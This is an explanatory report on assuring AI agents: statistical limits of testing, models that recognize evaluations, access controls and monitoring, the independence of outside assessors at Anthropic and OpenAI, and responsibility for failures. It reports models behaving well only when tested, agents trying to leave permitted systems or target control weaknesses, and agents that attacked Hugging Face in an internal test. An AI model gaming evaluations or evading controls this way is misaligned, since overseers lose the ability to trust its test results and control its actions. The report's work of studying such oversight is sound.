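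Agents can also try again after failing. If each attempt to get past a control has a one-in-10,000 chance of success, an agent that makes 1,000 attempts has almost a 10% chance of getting through at least once. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) proposes statistical certificates that bound the probability that an agent completes a multi-step task within a set number of attempts. An assessor who measures a control's failure rate per attempt would also need to know how many attempts the agent can make before someone stops it.

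Real use also differs from the test. Suppose 1% of a hospital's letters are handwritten and the test included none. The agent could get every handwritten letter wrong after a flawless test, and the hospital would see 20 wrong doses a day. Small differences can matter too. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which minor changes to the form of a request made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time.

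Some users also deliberately look for failures. *SCARCE* (2026) argues that a developer should ask how often a model will break its safety rules when a given fraction of its users are adversarial. If one task in 10,000 comes from an attacker and one attack in ten works, there will be ten successful attacks a day on an agent that does a million tasks a day. But that estimate won't last, because an attacker who finds a reliable trick can repeat it and share it. Random testing cannot show how long a determined person would need to find such a trick.

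Retraining the model can also set n back to zero. If a developer updates its model every month, it would have seven newer versions to test by the time a seven-month test of the first one finished.

Finally, a failure rate counts all failures equally. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a way to bound the chance of encountering failures that testing has not revealed. This bound is closer to what a hospital wants to know than the rate of a familiar error, but the paper acknowledges that the bound ignores how much harm an unseen failure would do. For example, a misspelled drug name and a fatal overdose would each count once.

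### Models that recognize a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave well only during the test. This problem is different from the errors above, which come from the design of the test or from changes in how people use the system.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which has two co-authors at AISI, reports that frontier models can often recognize evaluations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models and found that a simple classifier could use their internal activity to distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts, with an area under the curve above 70%, against 50% for guessing. This suggests that the models represent the difference internally, though not that they act on it. The paper also describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned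 that it might be in a test. Apollo was cautious about its Astra results partly for the same reason.

Some evidence suggests that recognizing a test often has little effect on a model's behavior. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study of 25 models, in which only five complied with requests at rates that differed by more than one percentage point depending on whether they appeared to be under observation. It also cites a 2026 study which found that models' stated suspicions had a limited effect on what they did. The evidence that models recognize tests is much stronger than the evidence that they change their behavior as a result.

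A small average effect is still a problem for a claim about rare failures. Suppose a model recognizes 90% of its tests and always behaves well in those. Then only 3,000 of 30,000 clean trials are evidence of how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking, so the upper bound on its failure rate in that situation is one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000. If the model recognizes every test, no number of trials would provide that evidence.

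Assessors can partly counter a model's ability to recognize tests. Li and colleagues built their benchmark partly to measure how easily models can identify particular evaluations, so that testers can find and replace the most obvious ones. Tests based on real work, like OpenAI's replay of internal coding tasks, should be harder to recognize. Assessors can also compare runs in which the model's output mentions a possible test with runs in which it doesn't, although a model might recognize a test without mentioning it.

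### A proposal for statistical certificates

Levy and Perl think regulators should certify AI systems against an explicit failure rate. Under their proposal, a public authority first sets the highest acceptable rate and specifies the range of inputs that the certificate covers. The developer then uses statistical tools called RoMA and gRoMA to calculate an upper bound on the actual failure rate. The system passes if the bound is no higher than the limit. The tools do not need access to the model's weights.

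One example is a network that recognizes pedestrians for a car's emergency brakes. RoMA starts with one picture that the network classifies correctly and creates many slightly altered copies, for instance to mimic glare or a scratched lens. For each copy, it records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and applies a mathematical transformation if they don't. If the original or transformed scores fit the curve, RoMA can use it to estimate how often the network would choose a wrong answer, even if this never happened in the sample. gRoMA repeats the process for a random set of pictures, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

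The method can go beyond the rule of three because it assumes a bell curve, and that assumption is the weakest part of the argument. A one-in-a-billion event is about six standard deviations from the average. A thousand altered pictures will rarely include one more than four standard deviations away, so they can't show whether the curve still fits at six. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling may miss a small but catastrophic set of inputs, and that the method could then certify an unsafe system.

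The margin for sampling error is a separate difficulty. Levy and Perl point out that developers can calculate the required sample in advance, using a formula called Hoeffding's inequality. For a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, they would need about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pictures, which would take a computer 73 years to check at a billion pictures a second. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formula is very conservative, and a limit of one in 1,000 would need only about 2.3 million pictures. The method therefore looks more useful for moderate limits than for the aviation target in their example.

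The method suits language models poorly. When researchers added random typing errors to text, the scores often failed the check for a bell curve, which removes the formal guarantee. RoMA's estimate was still close in one exhaustive check (94.44% against a true figure of 94.61%), but the gap of 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times larger than one in a billion. Levy and Perl suggest certifying a narrower range of inputs for which the bell curve holds. Checking every possible input instead is impractical for networks with more than a few thousand neurons, and frontier models are far larger.

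A certificate would not cover attackers or inputs outside the specified range. For the hospital agent, a certificate might cover spelling mistakes in letters but not a dose that a specialist changed by telephone. The developer would also have to repeat the sampling after any material update. The braking example is a proof of concept, and Levy and Perl leave a full trial on a real system to future work.

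The first stage is valuable even if the second needs better tools. Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer sets its own limit. A limit that a public authority sets before anyone has seen the results is harder to adjust to suit a product, and patients could challenge that limit.

### What can supplement tests

Littlewood and Strigini mainly advised designing systems that don't depend on software being extremely reliable. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Any further reliability the system needed had to come from separate safety mechanisms.

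Restricting what the hospital agent can do works in the same way. Suppose the agent tries to leave its permitted systems in one task in 10,000, and the access controls fail to stop one attempt in 1,000. If these two failures are independent, an attempt succeeds once in 10 million tasks, or about once every 14 years at this hospital. The assessor can check the first rate with roughly 30,000 failure-free trials and the second with roughly 3,000, whereas testing the combination directly would take 30 million.

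The agent's failures and the access control's failures must actually be independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which programmers separately wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. An agent and an access control are less alike than two such versions, but a capable agent may aim its attempts at a weakness in the control. The 3,000 trials should therefore include the cleverest attacks the assessor can devise.

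Evidence about design and process helps the assessor judge how likely a flaw is before testing starts. Suppose the access controls are either sound or have a flaw that lets through one unauthorized attempt in 1,000. With no other evidence, the assessor might give each possibility a 50% chance, and a test that blocked all 3,000 attempts would reduce the chance of a flaw to about 5%. If a code review had already reduced that chance to 10%, the same test result would reduce it to about 0.5%.

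The starting figure needs support, because an optimistic assessor could otherwise choose one that presupposes the system is safe. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes *conservative Bayesian inference*, a way to combine prior evidence with failure-free operation without overstating safety. Even a perfect track record provides limited support. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a method that has succeeded on all ten of its products still has about an 8% chance of failing on the next, even if all the products are similar. Mathematical proofs can provide strong evidence about a simple access control, but they apply to a description of the system, and the installed version may differ from it.

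Staged release lets the supplier gain experience while few people are exposed. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warns that it could be impossible to gauge driverless cars' safety accurately until many of them are on the road, and the same is probably true of AI agents. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a rough guide to how fast to expand. Suppose one hospital has used the agent for 30,000 tasks over 15 days without a serious failure. An observer who started with no opinion would put the chance of a serious failure in the next 3,000 tasks at about 9%. If the supplier immediately expanded to 300 hospitals, the agent would complete 600,000 tasks a day, and the chance of at least one serious failure on the first day would be about 95%.

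The early stages also use real letters and staff, which removes much of the difference between test and use. But patients bear the risk, so the first hospitals should have a pharmacist approve each edit.

Monitoring in service can then add trials much faster than a laboratory can. If an agent does a million tasks a day, three days with no detected failures could support an upper bound of one failure in a million tasks. If the monitor catches only 60% of failures, the bound rises to one in 600,000, so staff should plant known errors to measure how many the monitor catches. Monitoring can also show when conditions are outside the range the assessor tested. Levy and Perl suggest that a car should then switch to a low-risk maneuver, and the hospital agent could pass unfamiliar letters to a pharmacist.

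Monitoring is most useful for mistakes that staff can correct. If a pharmacist catches a wrong dose before the patient takes it, the hospital learns something about the failure rate with little harm done. But if the agent deletes the hospital's only copy of its medication records, a better estimate of how often that happens is not much help.

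## Who should do the checking, and what makes them independent?

Most hospitals could not run 30,000 trials of an AI agent or measure how many errors its monitor misses, so they would depend on someone else's results. Suppose the agent's supplier picks a laboratory, pays it, decides which systems it may examine and reads the report before publication. Even if the laboratory's staff were honest and skilled, the hospital would have little idea what the supplier had withheld from the laboratory. To judge whether an assessor is independent, the hospital has to ask about each of these arrangements separately.

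### How a company can influence its assessor

| Question | What the company could do | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the assessor? | Pick a lenient one, or drop a strict one | The reasons for the choice, and a list of past assessors |
| Who pays? | Threaten to withhold the next contract | The share of the assessor's income that comes from the company |
| Who sets the scope? | Leave out the riskiest system | The assessor's original proposal, next to the agreed scope |
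| Who controls access? | Refuse or delay records and interviews | A dated log of requests and answers |
| Who can block publication? | Remove or delay bad findings | The publication clause, and the assessor's account of any redactions |
| Who can work for whom afterwards? | Offer jobs to assessors who go easy on it | Disclosures of shares, other contracts and job offers |

A company may be able to weaken a check through any one of four things: choosing the assessor, paying it, employing its staff or controlling its access. PIP selected and paid the notified body that missed its fraud, and Boeing employed the people who made certification findings on the FAA's behalf. An assessor that refuses payment still needs the company to grant it access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, says in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that evaluators know their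 privileged access "comes at a cost".

Companies also have good reasons to keep some control. They have to protect model weights from theft, keep customers' data private and correct factual mistakes in a draft. A check can still be independent as long as the company can't use these controls to hide a bad finding without readers noticing. If a report states that the company refused access to a system, readers can draw their own conclusions.

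### The terms that Anthropic and OpenAI set in 2026

The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) show how restrictive the usual terms were a year earlier. Assessors needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing, and the outputs of unreleased models counted as confidential. OpenAI offered to pay all its assessors and said that payment never depended on the results.

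In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of October 5, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies worried that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. One idea under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

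Anthropic announced its terms for outside evaluators on October 15. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the company is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions. The third adds employee-level access, which six METR staff have.

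OpenAI announced its program on November 16 with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose all four and must approve the people Transluce sends |
| Payment | METR takes no money from AI companies | METR and Transluce take no payment, and OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs |
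| Scope | Risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices | A separate agreed topic for each assessor |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, records and staff |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question publicly | OpenAI can request redactions, and Apollo and Transluce can say how these affect their conclusions |
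| Conflicts of interest | Evaluators should hold no shares in the company | OpenAI has rules on disclosing conflicts and on cooling-off periods |

METR's terms at Anthropic are the strongest in either program, but they don't apply to Anthropic's other evaluators. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. It is in the first tier and needs approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

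Accenture, a consulting firm, is a more awkward choice. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. Yet Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, while conceding that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI. In December 2025, the two companies announced a joint business group to sell services built on Claude, Anthropic's model, so a harsh public finding about Claude could cost Accenture sales.

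The four assessors at OpenAI have different jobs. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment evaluations.

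Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use it to improve safety. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work. The work may be very useful, but if OpenAI directs it, it would be a first-party check in ISO/IEC's vocabulary. Mowshowitz also relays a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He takes the refusal as a good sign about Goodfire's motives, but a hospital would want to know whether the company under assessment might buy the assessor.

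### Does OpenAI's program keep its promise?

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the group's access is not comparable to that. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. This rule would probably deter employees who want to report a problem without their managers finding out.

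Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it, a step called *attestation*, or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been switched off for a weekend, Apollo could publish this only if the system's logs showed the gap or OpenAI confirmed it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions. The rule reasonably keeps rumors out of the report, but it works badly for problems that left no record.

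A more serious restriction is that Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test, so this rule could keep the public from learning about the same type of danger. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings and can hear disputes about access and redactions. The committee has authority, but it belongs to the organization under assessment.

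OpenAI replies that there are no standards for embedded assessments yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, says the assessors have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

Mowshowitz welcomes the program as voluntary work with credible partners but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. That seems right. The terms are better than those of 2025, when OpenAI required written approval, and assessors can at least disclose many of the limits they work under. But OpenAI should not describe access to "selected models, records and staff" as the access an employee has.

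### What assessors have published since

On November 5, METR published two reports on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. They came from an earlier arrangement that Anthropic describes as separate from the new program. Still, they show what happens when a developer grants generous access and keeps the right to redact.

METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, with effort equal to about two and a half full-time people, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate on one index of capabilities, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the speedup at the time of the report,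 perhaps 80%.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses in its opening note that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk, so readers can't check much of it. METR could still state its main conclusions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. The argument is serious, but it also suits Anthropic's commercial interests. A second assessor could resolve much of this problem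 by reading the redacted evidence and publishing only whether it supports METR's conclusions.

The other report is more encouraging about independence, because Anthropic let METR publish a disagreement with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

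### Six days with the Hugging Face records

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was a harder test of access, because OpenAI was letting outsiders examine a serious failure of its own. The investigators, two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, originally had two days at OpenAI. After they pointed out gaps in the data, the investigation grew to six days over three visits. Reuters reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit.

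The volume of material was also a problem. METR's August report on the incident found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Three people working eight hours a day for six days would have about seven seconds to review each one. The researchers therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' outputs often lacked key details or were wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

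The conclusions may still be right, but the investigators couldn't confidently rule out something important in the records they never read. They could have estimated how much the AI agents missed by reading a random sample themselves, as an assessor would for any automated monitor.

OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction.

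The investigators deserve credit for admitting this. They knew, without OpenAI having to threaten them, that a report which embarrassed the company too much might make the next developer refuse an investigation. Unlike editorial control, a legal right to investigate would have removed that pressure, because no developer could then refuse.

### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid its auditors

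The best experimental evidence on auditors' incentives comes from pollution control in India. The state of Gujarat required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor each year. The auditor measured the factory's emissions and reported them to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with 473 factories. About half, chosen at random, kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers and the regulator made several changes together:

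- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent other teams to repeat a random share of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke). Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many auditors had simply reported a number just below the limit.

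Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts among the worst polluters. The average cut was modest compared with how much pollution varies between factories, but it was still an improvement, and it came from changing the auditors' incentives without tightening any pollution limit.

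Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people. The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them all together.

### How far does this apply to AI?

Gujarat's auditors measured emissions, which had an agreed unit and a legal limit, so a second team could put a probe in the same chimney and catch a false reading. AI assessors can similarly check a narrow claim about a fixed model by rerunning a sample of the tests. But OpenAI and AISI got very different results when they tested whether Astra stayed in scope, which could happen without either being dishonest. Re-checks would catch invented results more easily than a badly chosen test.

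Random assignment also works better with hundreds of factories and many auditors, but there are only a few frontier developers and a few organizations that can assess them. If only METR can do a particular job, random assignment would always select METR.

The biggest difference from Gujarat's auditors is that several of the leading AI assessors already refuse payment from developers. They still depend on developers for access, so paying them from a central pool would not fix their main weakness. They also have reputations for caring about safety, which makes it unlikely that anyone at METR is inventing numbers as Gujarat's auditors did.

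That could change if governments require audits and a commercial industry develops to sell them. Thousands of companies like the hospital's supplier would then choose an auditor, and many would want a cheap one that causes no trouble. The Gujarat results would apply much more directly to that market. Governments would be wise to settle who chooses and pays the auditors before the market exists, because auditors and their clients would resist later changes.

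### Pooled funding and assigned assessors

A pool would collect money from developers, perhaps in proportion to their revenue or computing power, and a separate body would pay the assessors. No developer could then punish an assessor by ending its contract. A voluntary pool would only partly solve the problem, since a company that disliked a report could stop contributing, so the fee would have to be compulsory.

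The amounts would be small for frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of their most demanding audits at several million dollars a year. If six developers each needed $5 million of work, the pool would have to raise $30 million annually. Small suppliers would need a lower fee.

The body that runs the pool could also assign the assessors. It would need the power to guarantee them access, since an assigned assessor who is denied access is no better off than an invited one. It should also match assessors to the work, because a purely random draw might send an expert in deception to evaluate a biological risk. Drawing at random from a short list of qualified assessors would be a reasonable compromise.

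Companies tend to dislike losing the choice of who checks them. Issuers of certain complex securities had been choosing and paying the credit rating agencies that rated those securities. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Senate voted to have a board assign the agencies instead. The final law of 2010 called for the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first, and the commission never put the system in place.

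### Checking the assessors

*Accreditation* means a recognized body has confirmed an assessor's competence and impartiality. It would help the hospital distinguish a serious laboratory from a company that started selling AI audits last month. But European authorities had approved PIP's notified body too, so accreditation doesn't ensure an assessor does a particular job well.

An accreditor would also need a standard for judging assessors, and the field has only started to write one. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations, has published minimum operating conditions called AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document the terms of its work at OpenAI. A standard like this can show that an assessor had limited access, but someone still has to judge whether the assessor's tests were good.

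In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board oversees the firms that audit public companies. Congress set it up through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, in response to the collapse of the energy company Enron the year before. Enron had hidden debts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, failed to expose. In 2000, Andersen had earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and another $27 million for other work there.

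The board registers the firms that audit public companies, reads the files behind a selection of their audits and can fine them. It inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its money comes from compulsory fees, paid mostly by public companies, so a company can't cut the board's budget by withdrawing. The act also bars auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. If someone from the audit team takes a top finance job at the client, the firm generally cannot audit that client for a year.

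Companies still choose and pay their auditors under this system, though a board committee has to make the decision instead of managers. In 2023, inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The accounts in those audits may still have been right, and the inspectors deliberately pick some risky audits. But these firms have decades of experience and detailed standards, and few outsiders would have known about the gaps without inspections.

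An overseer for AI could read an assessor's test logs, compare the assessor's conclusions with the evidence that a developer had redacted, and investigate complaints about access. A rule like the one on other services would require Accenture to choose between evaluating Claude and helping businesses adopt it. The rule about later jobs would be harder to copy because the field is small and many good assessors learned their skills at the developers (METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI). A waiting period would reduce the temptation without permanently excluding these assessors.

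### Could governments do the testing?

Government testers don't need a developer's money, and they can use classified knowledge about weapons that a nonprofit should not have. One of these testers, AISI, found a problem during its work on Astra that OpenAI's own tests had missed.

AISI tests models by agreement with the developers, so it depends on their cooperation much as METR does. Government testers also answer to ministers, who may want an AI company to invest in their country or supply their armed forces. And governments struggle to do all the checking themselves, which is why the FAA delegates so much certification work to aircraft manufacturers.

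Governments might do best to test for the most serious risks themselves and use their legal powers to give other assessors access. A law could grant accredited assessors the right to enter a developer's premises and penalize them if they leak what they see. Private organizations could then do most of the checking without worrying that a developer won't invite them back.

### Are there enough assessors?

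Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the banks they inspect. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, thinks the arrangement compares poorly, though he prefers it to having nobody. He argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get teams of resident examiners and rotating staff, while six people at a frontier developer will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

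METR relies on donations from individuals and philanthropic organizations, and on public bodies such as AISI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. In 2024 it received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic program. By comparison, Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). At that rate, Anthropic would spend the equivalent of METR's grant in about a month.

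The people who can find a hidden flaw in a frontier model are the ones developers most want to hire, and a company seeking a trillion-dollar valuation can outbid a nonprofit. Governments and foundations could pay for training and offer better salaries, but that alone would not fix the shortage quickly because it takes years to become good at this work.

Assessors will therefore keep relying on AI for much of their reading, and this creates a new dependence. Anthropic gave METR free tokens (the units in which developers charge for model use), which METR mostly used to analyze data about Anthropic. If an assessor uses a developer's model to look for faults in the developer's own systems, the model could share those systems' blind spots, which would be a common-cause failure. Assessors could reduce this risk by repeating important analyses with another company's model.

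## How can responsibility for a failure be fixed to a named person?

An assessor can report that the hospital agent is unsafe, but someone at the hospital or its supplier has to act on the report. If nobody does and a patient dies, the family will ask whose job it was. Many people may have contributed. The frontier developer trained the model, the supplier wrote the agent's instructions, a hospital administrator set its permissions, a clinic sent an ambiguous letter, and a pharmacist didn't notice the wrong dose. Each of them can point to someone else who could have prevented the death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to say who is responsible for what it did.

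### The responsibility gap

A learning system makes this harder still, because it may do something that none of these people foresaw. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that it can then be unjust to hold anyone responsible. He reasoned that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently. With an ordinary machine, who had control depends on the operating manual. If the machine does what the manual describes, the operator is responsible for the result, because she switched it on knowing what it would do. If it does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.

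Matthias describes an elevator system that learns from the traffic in its building. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since installation. It also learns by trial and error, so it has to make some errors. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

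Unlike the elevator, most language models today don't keep adjusting their weights during use, so a developer can at least test the version that customers will get. But Matthias also gave reasons that fit these models well. Nobody can read what a neural network has learned from its weights, and an agent acts out of its creator's sight, so the creator may not hear about a fault until much later.

### Assigning duties before the failure

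The usual reply is that a person can have a duty to guard against a kind of harm without being able to predict the particular act. A dog's owner doesn't know whom it will bite, but we can still expect her to keep it on a lead. The hospital's medical director can't predict which dose the agent will get wrong, but she knows it will sometimes get one wrong. If her duty is to make sure pharmacists can stop the agent and that someone has tested the stop, she has as much control over that as over any other part of her job.

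Matthias mentions in a footnote that the elevator's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning about its dangers, though he treats that as a separate point. For the patient's family, it could be the main point. They can demand that people took the precautions they had agreed to take, even though they can't reasonably demand that someone predicted the exact error.

The reply doesn't close the gap completely, because everyone might carry out their duties well and the agent might still kill someone. Matthias describes a technician who steers a Mars rover by remote control and loses it in a sandstorm. In such cases society blames nobody and shares the cost, for example through insurance. That seems right for the hospital agent too, as long as someone still has to explain what happened and the patient's family gets compensation without having to prove fault. But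 an investigator must check whether each person carried out their duties before concluding that nobody was at fault, and this is much easier if the hospital wrote those duties down beforehand.

### How existing rules name people

Several industries already assign duties to a named person. Their rules differ a lot in how much power that person has and what happens to them after a failure.

| Named role | Duty | Power | Sanction |
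|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot in command (US) | Operate the aircraft safely | Final authority over the aircraft, including the right to break flight rules in an emergency | A fine, or suspension or loss of the pilot's certificate |
| Accountable executive (US aviation) | Make sure the company's safety management works | Final authority over operations, and control of money and staff | None in the rule itself; the FAA acts against the company |
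| Person responsible for regulatory compliance (EU medical devices) | Ensure that devices conform before release, documents stay current and incident reports go out | Protection from disadvantage at work, but no explicit right to block a release | Depends on national law |
| Responsible corporate officer (US food, drugs and medical devices) | Prevent violations or correct them promptly | Whatever authority the job carries | A criminal conviction, with up to a year in prison for a first offense |
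| Senior manager (UK banks) | Take reasonable steps to keep a stated area within the rules | Leadership of that area | A fine or a ban from the industry |
| Authorised self-driving entity (UK automated vehicles) | Answer for how the vehicle drives itself | Control of the design and its updates | Fines or loss of authorization for the company; possible prosecution of a nominated individual over false safety information |

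The eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (2026), part of the US government's online text of its regulations, makes the pilot directly responsible for the aircraft and gives the pilot the final say. The pilot may break a rule in an emergency but must send the FAA a written report if it asks for one. Under the legal definition quoted by AOPA, an American pilots' association, the pilot in command has been designated "before or during the flight", so investigators don't have to work out after a crash who was supposed to be in charge.

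The accountable executive has similar authority over a whole company. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Safety Management Systems* (2025) requires each airline to identify one person who has final authority over its operations and controls the money and staff they need. The executive appoints managers to do most of the safety work but keeps ultimate responsibility for the results. The company also has to state which levels of management may accept a safety risk, so a junior engineer can't accept one for the whole company. Companies that both design and build aircraft have until May 2027 to put the same system in place.

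The person responsible for regulatory compliance under the EU's Medical Device Regulation has a weaker position. Article 15 requires this person to be suitably qualified and forbids the manufacturer to disadvantage them for doing the job properly. But it doesn't provide a budget or a veto, so a manufacturer could appoint a conscientious expert and still overrule them when a launch is due.

American food and drug law can hold executives criminally liable for violations they had the responsibility and power to prevent. In the early 1970s, FDA inspectors found rodents in warehouses belonging to Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. The agency wrote to the company's president, John Park. He asked a subordinate, who assured him that staff were dealing with the problem, but inspectors found rodents again. A jury convicted Park, and the court fined him $250. The Supreme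 Court upheld the conviction in 1975, in *United States v. Park*. Prosecutors didn't have to prove that Park had intended or taken part in the violation. They had to show that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or correct it, and he could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to do so.

The doctrine can lead to prison. In 2015 a judge sentenced two egg company executives to three months each over a salmonella outbreak, although they had not known that the eggs were contaminated. That is a harsh penalty for someone who didn't know, and it would be even harder to justify for an AI executive unless the law first specified the required precautions.

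Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 shows how a legislature can divide responsibility when a machine takes over part of a person's job. While an authorised car drives itself, the person in the driver's seat, called the *user-in-charge*, is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives. The authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, answers to the regulator instead. The user becomes responsible again once the car has asked her to take over and given her enough time to do so. She remains responsible throughout for matters such as insurance. If nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator has duties for the journey. The government planned to bring the act fully into operation in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how well these handovers of responsibility will work in court.

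### The fine on TSB's chief information officer

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016. Each senior manager needs a regulator's approval and has a written statement of responsibilities. Parliament originally intended that, if a breach occurred in a manager's area, the manager would have to prove that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. It dropped this requirement before the regime began, so the regulator has to prove that the manager didn't take those steps.

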